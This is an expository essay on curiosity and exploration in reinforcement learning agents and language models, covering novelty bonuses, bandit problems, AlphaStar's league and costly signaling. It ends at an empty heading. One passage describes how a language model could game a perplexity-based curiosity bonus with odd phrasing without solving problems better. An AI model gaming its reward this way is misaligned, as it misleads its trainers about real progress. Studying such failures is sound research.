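Exactly the same screen rarely appears twice in a video game, so Bellemare and colleagues estimated N. They trained a model that gives every screen a probability, and checked how much that probability rose when the model saw the screen once more. If it rises from ρ to ρ′, the estimate is

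N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A rise from 0.10 to 0.18 gives an N of about 1, so the screen is nearly new. A rise from 0.10 to 0.11 gives an N of about 9.

Another kind of bonus rewards surprise. A network f predicts what the agent will see after it takes action a in situation x, and the bonus is the squared error of that prediction:

‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x′ is the next screen and φ is a compact description of it, because predicting every pixel works badly.

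Random network distillation measures novelty in a more roundabout way. One network, g, has random weights that never change, so it turns each screen into a meaningless but fixed list of numbers. A second network, ĝ, learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the second network's error:

‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

Networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the bonus is low for familiar screens and high for new ones.

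The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had been building curious agents since 1990. He first rewarded them for prediction errors, but in 1991 he began to reward improvements in their predictions. If e₁ is the error on some event before the agent learns from it and e₂ is the error afterward, this reward for learning progress is

e₁ − e₂

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) restates the idea in terms of data compression. The agent stores everything it has observed and earns a reward for every bit it saves by finding a shorter description. Schmidhuber argues that art, music and jokes are by-products of the same drive. For example, a song is interesting while the listener is still discovering its patterns but becomes boring after ten hearings in a row. His evidence for this part of the theory is mostly anecdotal.

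Schmidhuber accepts that a sufficiently general learner would discover the value of curiosity by itself. He would still build curiosity in, because an agent with limited computing power and rare rewards could take far too long to discover its value. Singh and colleagues give a similar explanation of why evolution would make exploration rewarding.

### How a noisy screen traps an agent

Suppose a maze contains a television showing random static. Nobody can predict the next frame, so the prediction error never falls, and an agent rewarded for surprise has no reason to leave.

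Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that the average surprise is the sum of two quantities:

expected surprise = information gained about the world + unavoidable randomness

If an agent already knows that a coin is fair, each toss carries one bit of surprise but teaches the agent nothing about the coin. An agent rewarded for surprise is therefore rewarded for random outcomes as well as for outcomes it can learn from, though only the latter are useful.

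Rewarding learning progress avoids the trap because watching static never improves the agent's predictions. If the prediction error is 1.0 both before and after watching, the reward is zero. A new room where the error falls from 0.8 to 0.5 earns 0.3. A dark room where nothing changes also earns nothing once the agent can predict it perfectly.

In a second 2018 paper, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues put the television in a maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents rewarded for surprise took far longer to learn to reach the goal with the television there, although some eventually reached it consistently.

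Montezuma's Revenge can produce the same trap without a television. To stop agents from memorizing a fixed list of moves, researchers often make the game repeat the previous action at random. An agent at the edge of a room then can't predict whether its next step will take it through the door. In the experiments on random network distillation, an agent rewarded for prediction errors ended up going back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points.

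Random network distillation is less vulnerable, because its fixed network always gives the same answer for the same screen. But each frame of static is a new picture, so noise can still attract the agent for a time. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, compared several bonuses in a simulation where an agent explores a car's possible positions and speeds. In the noisy version, one extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. These are the average shares of the 100 combinations of position and speed that the agents visited:

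| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Noise reduced coverage least with learning progress, but without noise, learning progress covered less than prediction error. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is small, given that the results are averages of only five runs.

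Learning progress is also awkward to calculate, because it depends on how large the agent's error would have been before it learned. Hou and colleagues train a second network to estimate that error. With this method, an agent began to score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed about 50 million.

### Curiosity alone in 54 environments

The maze with the television was part of a larger experiment. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with no reward except surprise. The agents never received the score or a signal that a game had ended.

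Curious agents using the best method of describing the screen scored higher than random agents in 75 percent of the Atari games. Random play is a low standard, and in a few games the curious agents did worse than random. But in Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

Curious agents often scored points as a by-product. In Breakout, each brick removed leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full wall of bricks, which the agent has seen many times, so it learned to stay alive. Curiosity also helped agents find a rare reward. In the nine-room maze without a television, agents trained only to reach the goal never found it, while those with an added reward for surprise usually learned to reach it every time.

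Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works so well in games because designers build them to lead a curious player onward. If so, the result may be due as much to the games' design as to curiosity. A warehouse or an accounting system doesn't offer something new each time a worker does the job correctly.

In one experiment, curious agents played both sides of the table tennis game Pong. They learned to keep up longer rallies, which eventually became so long that the game program malfunctioned. Neither side gained anything by winning a point, so their games look more like two children playing catch than like AlphaZero's practice games.

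### From zero points to beating people

In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues made the first big advance in Montezuma's Revenge by giving their agent a bonus for rarely seen screens. The agent averaged about 3,700 points and consistently got through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. One run reached 6,600 points.

In 2018, a curiosity bonus called random network distillation raised the average score to 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. The same learning algorithm averaged 2,497 without the bonus. The best agent often found 22 rooms, and one run passed the first level and scored 17,500.

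The agents seldom went further because they used their keys too early. The level has four keys and six doors, and the last room is behind two of them. To reach it, a player has to leave easier doors shut and give up the points for opening them. Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus helps with short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not with plans that span a whole level.

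Once these agents had collected all the rewards they had learned to get, they often began to interact with dangerous objects. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suspect that these moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach. This behavior comes closer to Burghardt's criteria for play than the foragers' box opening does. It is rewarding in itself, brings no points, and begins when the agent has nothing more urgent to do, as play does in well-fed meerkats.

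Go-Explore, a method from Uber's AI laboratory, then improved scores greatly without rewarding curiosity. *First return, then explore* (2020) argues that earlier agents failed because they forgot how to get back to promising places, or started exploring before they had returned to them. Go-Explore keeps a record of the places it has reached, returns to one, and explores from there. The first version, described in *Go-Explore* (2019), explored by taking random actions for 100 frames at a time, without a neural network. A network learned to play only afterward, from the best routes. Sorg and colleagues' bird also did better with a memory of the corridors it had checked than with the best reward for novelty.

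In 2020 DeepMind's *Agent57* became the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari test, including Montezuma's Revenge. It used curiosity rewards and learned how much weight to give them. But it trained for up to 90 billion frames per game, about 47 years of play at normal speed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor that needed far fewer frames.

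*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) uses novelty to guide a search rather than to reward an agent. Its program runs many copies of a game at once, making random moves in each for 3 to 20 steps at a time. It then picks the surviving copy with the most points and moves the dead ones to that copy's position. If scores are tied, it picks the copy on the least familiar screen, as measured by random network distillation. No agent learns to seek novelty, but a network later learns to play from the routes the search found.

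This search explored about ten times as efficiently as agents with curiosity rewards, and the resulting networks set records in Montezuma's Revenge among methods that used no special knowledge of the game. The search requires a simulator that can return to any earlier moment. Animals and robots outside a simulation can't go back in this way, so they may still need a drive that works in a single life.

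### What language models inherited from people

Language models face a version of the same problem when they train on tasks with checkable answers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the model typically gets no reward until it has finished its answer. Random attempts would be hopeless, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

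Pretraining removes most of this difficulty. Before a model attempts its first task, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, most of it by people. It has seen many worked solutions and can already solve some problems, so reinforcement learning has successes to strengthen. People did much of the exploring over centuries and wrote down what they found, so the model starts with much of the common sense that DQN lacked.

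Training on checkable tasks can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. It strengthens methods that already succeed, and rewarding correct answers does nothing to preserve rarer methods that might solve harder problems. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) offers indirect evidence of this. Its agents trained over several attempts at each task, so exploring in an early attempt could improve a later one, as in Bradly Stadie's experiments. They kept more of the original model's variety than agents with ordinary training and succeeded more often. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that language models explore unfamiliar text-based worlds poorly, and that training them specifically to explore improves their results. The models tested included GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are no longer among the strongest.

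Training a model without rewards at first can also help. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which six small models first trained on their own unchecked answers to mathematics problems. Their average scores rose by 2.4 to 12.9 points. After a second stage with rewards, they finished 0.4 to 3.1 points ahead of models that had received rewards throughout. Xiong and colleagues compare this to rats that learn a maze before it contains any food. But the first stage makes a model more likely to repeat the answers it already gives, and does nothing to favor unfamiliar ones.

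In 2025, Runpeng Dai and colleagues added an explicit curiosity bonus that rewards a language model for answers with high perplexity, meaning answers the model itself considered unlikely. Perplexity is 2 if the model gave each token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gave each token a probability of 0.1.

A model can game this bonus by choosing rare words and strange phrasing, which can raise its perplexity from 2 to 10 without changing how it solves the problem. Giving the bonus only for correct answers would help, but an oddly worded correct answer would still get a larger bonus than a plain one. The goblins in ChatGPT's answers show how a reward for style can spread an unwanted verbal habit.

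Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, agree that such bonuses can help a model search more widely and escape from a mediocre solution. But they object to calling the bonuses curiosity, because the reward depends on the model's own words and not on anything it has found out about the world.

### Five requirements for a curious agent

Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, propose five requirements:

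1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Those predictions improve during the task because of what the agent observes.
3. The agent chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them.
4. What it learns remains available after the original observations have left its context, the limited stretch of text a model can take into account at once.
5. The agent decides for itself what to investigate.

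An agent that meets the first four is curious within a subject that someone else has chosen. Only open-ended curiosity requires the fifth. For example, a curious agent studying a new material would predict what each experiment would show under each of its hypotheses, rather than test them in any order. It would then run the experiment that best distinguishes between its hypotheses and use the result to choose the next experiment.

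They conclude that current language model agents "do not explore curiously; they explore stochastically". The agents vary their actions and receive new information, but the network that turns this information into the next action stays the same. One of the exceptions they name is WorldLLM, which keeps a list of hypotheses in plain language, revises them as evidence comes in, and chooses actions according to how badly it predicts their results. It meets the first four requirements without changing the model's weights.

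WorldLLM makes it hard to base the verdict on fixed weights. Language models also learn in context, meaning their predictions improve as they read more observations, even though their weights don't change. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning can meet the first two requirements. They argue that it fails the third, because the agent acts to complete its task and not to improve its predictions, and the fourth, because the improvement is lost once the text is gone.

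The paper adds that changing the prompt could not fix either failure. This seems too strong. A user can ask an agent to run whichever experiment would best separate its hypotheses and to save its conclusions in a file. An agent that does this well appears to meet both requirements, although the motive comes from the user. The paper proposes tests that could settle such cases, such as checking whether an agent's predictions stay accurate after its context is erased but its saved notes are kept. It also says that when the relevant processes are hidden inside a network, the right conclusion is that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", which is more cautious than its verdict on current agents.

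Elmoznino and colleagues examined whether in-context learning could provide a curiosity reward directly. They proved that no reward calculated from a model's predictions over a limited period can measure information gain correctly in every environment. But such a reward can come close when each experiment's result doesn't depend on earlier experiments. This is roughly true for a chemist who starts each test with a fresh sample, but not for a robot that moves objects around as it explores a room.

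AI's results in mathematics are a harder test of the verdict. In 2026, AI systems solved many well-known open problems. Somebody had already asked those questions, so the results are not evidence of the fifth requirement. Amayuelas and colleagues make the same point about AlphaEvolve and The AI Scientist, two systems that search for new algorithms and research results within limits that people set. But such systems do choose smaller questions along the way, just as someone proving a theorem must decide which special case to try first.

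Most human mathematicians also work on questions that others posed, and nobody concludes that they lack curiosity. But if the verdict is right, the results suggest that an agent can make major discoveries without being curious, as long as someone else supplies the question.

### Whether the drive outlasts training

Most curiosity bonuses shrink as the agent explores and learns. The count bonus falls with every visit, the error in random network distillation falls as the second network learns, and the reward for learning progress stops when there is nothing left to learn. In one of Hou and colleagues' tests, that reward fell to about zero after roughly 150 training steps.

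An agent keeps its drive to explore when its bonus shrinks, as long as training continues. When Hou and colleagues' agent entered an unfamiliar part of Montezuma's Revenge after about 20 million steps, its bonus rose sharply again. The drive had only been dormant, like a squirrel monkey's playfulness in the dry season.

An agent's curiosity usually disappears when training ends, because the bonus for seeing new things is part of the training program. The finished agent keeps habits that the bonus helped it acquire, such as a route to a distant room, but it no longer receives the bonus and stops learning from what it sees. In Go-Explore and in Mhammedi and Cohan's method, the network that finally plays the game never had a curiosity reward. An animal keeps learning throughout its life, so it continues to need curiosity.

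Some agents keep exploring after training. The language agents that trained over several attempts learned to investigate each new task before settling on an answer, because doing so had led to more successes. Developers have a commercial reason to preserve that habit if their agents will work in unfamiliar places. But those agents explore for the sake of the task, and training would remove the habit if it stopped improving their results.

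## Choosing between options whose payoffs change: when exploration stays worthwhile

Whether exploring keeps improving an agent's results depends largely on how fast its surroundings change. Researchers study this with the bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payoffs and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Each round, the gambler either exploits the machine that has paid best so far or explores a less familiar one. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) traces the problem to a 1933 paper on drug testing. Companies now face it when they set prices or choose which advertisements to show.

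### One safe option and one gamble

Suppose a known option pays 1 in every round. An untested option, the gamble, has a 0.1 chance of always paying 1.5, and otherwise always pays 0. Trying it once reveals which.

The gamble pays 0.15 on average in the round when the agent tests it, so the test costs 0.85. If the gamble turns out to be good, the agent earns an extra 0.5 in each later round. The chance of this is 0.1, so the test gains 0.05 on average for each later round. With m rounds left after the test, the value of the information is

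0.05 × m − 0.85

This is positive if m is more than 17. An agent with ten rounds left should never try the gamble, and an agent with a thousand should try it at once. After that first decision, neither has a reason to explore.

Now let the world change. Between rounds there is a probability h that a new draw decides whether the gamble is good. The agent hears that a redraw has happened but not how it came out, and the game never ends. Redraws are 1/h rounds apart on average, so an agent that tests right after each one has 1/h − 1 rounds in which to use the result. Testing pays if

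0.05 × (1/h − 1) > 0.85

which means that h must be below 1/18, or about 5.6 percent. An agent that tests after every redraw earns 1.05 − 0.9h per round on average, while an agent that never tests earns 1.

| Chance of a redraw, h | Average payoff with testing | Tests under the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | one, at the start |
| 0.001 | 1.049 | 1 round in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.041 | 1 round in 100 |
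| 0.05 | 1.005 | 1 round in 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | none |

Exploration therefore vanishes in a fixed world, lasts in a slowly changing one, and vanishes again when change is too fast.

Without the announcements, an agent still notices at once if the gamble goes bad while it is using it, but it can't see the gamble improve after giving up on it. If h is 0.01, the best plan is to recheck a bad gamble about every 80 rounds, and exploring then adds about 0.024 per round instead of 0.041. The threshold stays at 1/18. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, shows that this need for checking is general. Less random noise makes an option's payoff easier to estimate, but the agent still has to monitor options that may improve while it isn't using them.

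Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, give an example of change that is too fast for exploration to be worthwhile. One coin lands heads 99 percent of the time. A second coin is equally likely to be one that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, but at each step there is a 99 percent chance that another such coin replaces it. Heads pays a dollar. The best agent never tosses the second coin and earns an average of 99 cents a toss. Thompson sampling, a popular method that chooses each option as often as it seems likely to be the best, keeps trying the second coin and earns an average of at most 75 cents.

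The method fails because it ignores how soon information will go out of date. The three researchers' alternative explores quickly changing options less, and it did better in every changing environment they tried. Experiments in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggest that the advantage comes from exploring less and grows the faster information goes out of date.

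### The Gittins index and the price of change

The statistician John Gittins found the best possible plan for one large class of bandit problems. It gives each option a number, now called the Gittins index, and the agent always picks the option with the highest index. The index of an uncertain option is the guaranteed payoff that would be equally attractive.

Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, illustrate the idea with boxes. An open box contains 10. Two closed boxes may be empty, and each can be opened for a fee of 1. Box A has a 1/2 chance of containing 14, and box B has a 1/5 chance of containing 18. The agent can open both but keeps the contents of only one of the three boxes. If it could open only one closed box, A would be better. But when it can open both, the best plan is to start with B and open A only if B is empty. This yields an average of 11.4 after fees, compared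 with 11.3 for starting with A.

The index G of a box gives the right order. It is the value at which the expected gain from opening the box just covers the fee:

E[max(v − G, 0)] = fee

Here v is what the box contains and E is the average. G is 12 for A and 13 for B, so the agent opens B first. B's rare large prize makes it attractive because the agent can fall back on another box.

The same method works for the gamble if its payoff never changes but the game may end. Let γ be the probability that the game continues after each round. The index of the untested gamble is then

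0.15 / (1 − 0.9γ)

The gamble is worth about 1.38 when γ is 0.99, so the agent should test it before settling for a sure payment of 1. When γ is 0.9, the gamble is worth only 0.79, less than the sure payment. The two are worth the same when the chance that the game ends is 1/18, so a limited life discourages exploration exactly as much as redraws do.

Gittins's result assumes that an option stays the same while the agent isn't using it. If unused options change, finding the best plan is notoriously hard, although Scully and Terenin describe several problems where the index is still good but not optimal.

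Besbes and colleagues instead ask how much any agent must lose in a changing world. Regret is the difference between what an agent earns and what it would earn by choosing the best option in every round. If payoffs are fixed, good methods keep regret over T rounds to the order of √T. If the average payoffs of K options can shift by a total of V, the best achievable regret in the worst case is of the order of

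(K · V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. If V grows in proportion to T, regret does too, so the agent's average regret per round never shrinks toward zero. The proof divides time into blocks and makes one randomly chosen option slightly better in each block. The difference is so small that no agent can reliably find the better option before the next block begins.

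Besbes and colleagues observe that changing payoffs encourage more exploration, because old information becomes less relevant. But this effect has limits in the gamble, where at h = 0.1 an agent that never tests has a regret of 0.05 per round, and testing would raise it to 0.09.

### Does an efficient agent get bored?

Yudkowsky argued in an early essay on boredom that an efficient agent would explore without getting bored. He imagined an AI that wants only paperclips. At first it works hard to find better ways to make them. As improvements become rarer it searches less, and it ends up using the best method it has found repeatedly. People evolved boredom because it made them explore, but they now want novelty for its own sake.

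In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Soares and Yudkowsky imagine a superintelligence that controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat the tastiest cheesecake. It might spend a million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible cheesecake once. It would then turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. Exploration would take about a billionth of its resources.

Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an agent could learn from past cases which oddities tend to be worth investigating. This is their answer to the objection that nobody can calculate the benefit of looking into something for no particular reason, such as a discolored patch of ground that turns out to hide treasure. The agent might always investigate a strange squawking noise but examine odd patches of dirt only when that takes little effort. It could also set aside time for topics that seem unimportant, because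 doing so had been useful before. They think a superintelligence would most likely work this way.

Tim Tyler replied in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that the paperclip maker stops exploring only because it has run out of things to find. He argued that while most possibilities remain untried, any efficient optimizer should avoid going back to the same ones. Tyler regards this tendency as boredom and considers it useful to an agent whatever its goals are.

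Experiments with people support the idea that boredom helps manage exploration. In *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016), students earned points by predicting the next number from a virtual machine. They were most bored when the number was already on the screen, least bored when they could gradually learn what range to expect, and in between when the numbers were completely random. Another group, who could leave a game whenever they liked, stayed longest in the games they could learn from, although the games with visible answers paid best. Boredom pushed them toward information, but they earned fewer points than they would have by calculating which games paid best.

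*When should agents explore?* (Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2021) describes game-playing agents with a switch that does part of the job of human boredom. The agents can start exploring when their rewards differ from what they predicted, so the trigger is surprise, which is almost the opposite of the monotony that causes boredom. Across seven Atari games, agents that switched in and out of exploration during a game did better than those that explored one step at a time or for a whole game.

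Tyler and Yudkowsky mean partly different things by boredom. Tyler means a pattern of behavior, while Yudkowsky means a wish for novelty that people would keep even if it were useless. Whether an agent should behave as Tyler describes depends on whether payoffs change. Soares and Yudkowsky assume that the best cheesecake stays the best, so h is zero and exploration ends. If h is 0.01, Tyler is right that the agent should keep trying things, but it spends 99 rounds in 100 repeating itself, far from the varied life Yudkowsky hopes to preserve.

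### When curiosity emerges

Gwern expects training to produce curiosity only where curiosity raises reward. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, he says this requires an environment with enough novelty that evolution or training can't supply the answers in advance, but not so much that the answers are useless. The agent must also be able to act on what it learns, remember it, and live long enough for the benefits of learning to outweigh the effort. He notes that plants are never curious and that the young are more curious than the old. The gamble has similar requirements, since h has to be between zero and 1/18 and an agent that forgot its test results would gain nothing from testing.

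*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) tested some of these conditions by training a small language model to choose among three slot machines, with payoffs as its only reward. After each episode, the payoffs had a 1/n chance of changing. A score of 0 matches random choice, and 1 matches always knowing the best machine. When n was 30, the model scored 0.704 and Thompson sampling scored 0.614. The model's score fell to 0.325 when n was 3 and to 0.043 when n was 1, which is indistinguishable from random choice. Cutting the model's memory from 1,024 tokens to 32 reduced its score to about zero.

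So an agent can learn to explore from ordinary rewards, without an exploration bonus. But this model learned from records of randomly chosen actions, so the researchers had already supplied the exploration its training needed. It was less clear how much a long future matters. When training counted only the current episode's reward, the model still explored the slot machines, but it scored 0.408 in a maze-like game, compared with 0.670 when later episodes counted too.

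Agents can also fail to learn exploration that would be worthwhile. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman (2023) reports that agents trained to maximize total reward get stuck not exploring when exploration means giving up reward at first, as testing the gamble does. Norman instead trains one policy only to explore and another only to exploit.

Gwern points out that a population could explore without any curious members. Each agent could act on one guess about the world with complete conviction, while a shared model learns from the successes and the disasters. Sharing also changes the arithmetic of the gamble. Suppose N copies of an agent face the same gamble, and one copy tests it for all of them. Testing then pays if h is below

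N / (N + 17)

For a single agent this is 1/18, but for 100 copies it is about 0.85. Sharing therefore makes exploration worthwhile in worlds that change much faster. But each copy explores far less. At h = 0.01, the average copy spends one round in 10,000 on testing.

### AlphaStar's league

Payoffs change by chance in the worked example, but in a competition much of the change comes from rivals, because a winning strategy stops winning once others learn to counter it. Competition alone might therefore keep exploration worthwhile.

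DeepMind used rivals in this way to train AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, a war game in which players build armies in real time and see only part of the map. Many of the game's strategies beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that an agent practicing against itself may cycle through these strategies, forgetting old lessons as it learns new ones.

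Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how a league of 12 learning agents addressed this. The league regularly saved frozen copies of its agents as opponents for later games. It contained three types of agent:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, tried to beat everyone. They spent half of their games on saved players and met the ones they found hardest most often.
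- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents. When an exploiter could beat all three in more than 70 percent of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to a network that imitated human players. It then started looking for another weakness.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 agents, and the main agents ranked above 99.8 percent of human players. In a smaller experiment, adding both types of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. New strategies kept displacing old ones. By day 25, newer agents completely dominated an agent that had joined the league's strongest mix of strategies on day 20.

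AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful over time, which suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses left to find. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a later StarCraft project, notes that these exploiters could rarely catch up as training went on. In TStarBot-X's own league, exploiters that trained continually stayed competitive through 57 days. So whether rivals keep payoffs changing may depend on whether they can build on what they have already learned.

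The main agents had little need for a drive to explore. The exploiters tried different armies much faster than the main agents did, and records of 971,000 human games supplied a wide range of strategies. Training also penalized agents for moving too far from human play, which kept them from abandoning those strategies. Vinyals and colleagues considered this necessary because random experiments would almost never produce a working air force.

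### Digital Red Queen

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that she has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is. Biologists use the Red Queen's name for situations in which species must keep evolving because their rivals do. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory. Each warrior tries to make the others crash. Some scatter harmful instructions through the memory, some copy themselves, and some search for enemies before they attack.

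A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the warriors and suggested changes to them. At each moment of a battle, the surviving warriors share a fixed amount of credit. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it ends with 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5. In each round, the system evolved a new warrior to do well against the unchanged champions of earlier rounds. Kumar and colleagues ran this process from 96 human-written warriors.

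The researchers first evolved each warrior against a single fixed opponent. Together, the resulting specialists beat or tied 96.3 percent of 294 human designs, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9 percent. When warriors evolved over repeated rounds against changing opponents, individual warriors got better against human designs they had never faced, and one beat or tied about 85 percent of them.

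Warriors from separate runs also came to perform more alike against the same opponents, although their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. They estimate that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

The number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77 percent when each new warrior had to fight as many as ten earlier champions instead of only the latest one. But as the list of opponents grows, the task changes less each round, because the newest champion is one of two opponents in the second round and one of ten in the tenth. The warriors' behavior also changed less in later rounds.

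Competition can therefore end up requiring less exploration if it produces strategies that work against almost every opponent. The Core War result doesn't show that this always happens, because the old champions could not adapt. In a market or a real arms race, rivals adapt at the same time, and Kumar and colleagues suggest studying such cases next.

The system preserved variety by keeping the best warrior of each behavioral type, even if it was weak overall, because a poor design could lead to a good one. When Kumar and colleagues removed this feature, results got worse, especially in later rounds.

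### Exploring without enjoying it

In Core War, the search did this exploring without enjoying new designs. AlphaStar's exploiters kept finding new strategies because the league rewarded them for winning and then reset them. The designers of both competitions built in the exploration, so the competitors didn't need to value it.

Suppose one agent tests the gamble only when the calculation favors it, while another tests after every redraw because it enjoys finding out. At h = 0.01, both earn 1.041 per round, so the enjoyment gives no advantage. If h rises to 0.1, the first agent stops testing and earns 1 per round, while the second keeps testing and earns 0.96. Under Bostrom's assumptions, this 4 percent difference would be enough for the first type to take over.

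Agents in lasting competition can thus keep exploring as a policy but lose any delight in it. Delight has an advantage only where calculation is too difficult or takes too many resources, as with the simulated bird that couldn't remember which corridors it had checked.

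## Peacocks, bowerbirds and artists: display as a signal of quality

An agent that puts effort into something useless normally falls behind its rivals. But if others have to judge an agent before they mate with it, hire it or attack it, visible waste can show that it has strength to spare. This is the usual explanation of the peacock's tail, and some psychologists extend it to human art. If AI agents also have to prove their quality, competition might preserve something like art among them.

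Darwin proposed that animals compete for mates as well as for survival, and called the result sexual selection. Fights between rivals favor weapons such as horns, while mate choice favors ornaments. In *Aesthetic fitness* (2001), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller calls the peacock's tail a "fitness indicator", a trait that reveals its owner's health and genetic quality. A weak or sick peacock can't grow a large, symmetrical tail, and if he could, it would make him easier for a tiger to catch. A peahen that prefers large tails therefore tends to get a healthy father for her chicks.

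The evidence on peacocks is more mixed than this account suggests. Mendoza Straffon (2021), in *The Peacock Fallacy*, cites research suggesting that the tail may be unrelated to mating success, or may have evolved to impress rival males.

Bowerbirds, which live in Australia and New Guinea, are a better example for a theory of art. The male builds a structure called a bower and decorates it with berries, shells and flowers, which he replaces when they fade. The female builds a separate nest elsewhere and raises the young alone, so the male contributes only his genes. According to Miller, a golden bowerbird nine inches long may build a bower nine feet high. A young male needs several years of practice to build a good one. The best builders can mate with up to ten females a day, and the worst attract none.

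Building bowers may also require intelligence. Miller cites a comparison of 14 species, ten of them bowerbirds, in which brain size, adjusted for body size, correlated at about 0.8 with bower complexity. The 2026 review *Sexual Selection as a Driver of Shared Neural and Reproductive Mechanisms* describes an experiment with satin bowerbirds, which are eager to remove red objects from their bowers. Researchers covered red objects with barriers, and the males that removed the barriers fastest also mated more over two years. The review notes that the experiment used few tasks and counted matings rather than offspring.

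An ornament can also spread without revealing anything about its owner if it appeals to a taste that females already have for another reason, which biologists call sensory bias. Suppose females of a species eat bright berries and so notice bright colors quickly. A male who collects bright objects will get more of their attention, even if he is no healthier than his rivals. Both explanations can apply to the same ornament, since a display that began by attracting attention may come to indicate a male's quality once males compete to make larger ones.

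### Why the weak don't imitate the strong

A simple example shows how a display can be honest. Suppose an agent is either strong or weak, and others can't tell which by looking. If they believe it is strong, it gains 6. Each unit of display costs a strong agent 1 and a weak agent 3. If observers trust any agent that displays d units, a strong agent that does so gains

6 − d

and a weak agent gains

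6 − 3d

If observers ask for only one unit, a weak agent can imitate a strong one and still gain 3, so observers can't use the display to tell them apart. If they ask for two, the weak agent gains nothing by imitating and has no reason to do it, while the strong agent still gains 4. Asking for a third unit would only waste the strong agent's effort.

Now suppose an auditor can establish the same fact for a fee of 0.5.

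| Proof of strength | Strong agent's net gain | Weak agent's net gain if it tries |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of display | 5 | 3 |
| Two units of display | 4 | 0 |
| Three units of display | 3 | −3 |
| Audit | 5.5 | −0.5 |

A weak agent would fail the audit and lose its fee. A strong agent gains 1.5 by switching from display to the audit, so competition should eliminate the display even though agents need to prove their strength as much as before.

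### Does an honest signal have to be expensive?

In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that a signal is reliable only if it burdens the animal that sends it. Miller accepts this principle and argues that animals would evolve to ignore an ornament that imposed little burden, because unfit individuals could fake it.

In the example, however, honesty depends on what the display would cost a cheat. If each unit cost a weak agent 60 instead of 3, a tenth of a unit would deter it and would cost a strong agent only 0.1. A high cost also does not guarantee a useful signal. If each unit cost both types 3, two units would deter weak agents, but strong agents would gain nothing from the display. Miller states the condition correctly when he says that an ornament must be relatively more costly for an unfit animal than for a fit one. The biologists Dustin Penn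 and Szabolcs Számadó, whom Mendoza Straffon cites, rejected the handicap principle in 2020.

The dispute matters for Bostrom's argument about the future. Honest signaling requires only that faking brings no net benefit, so a proof of quality that uses fewer resources can replace a wasteful one. If honesty required waste, agents that needed to prove their quality would have to keep wasting something.

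### Miller's theory of art

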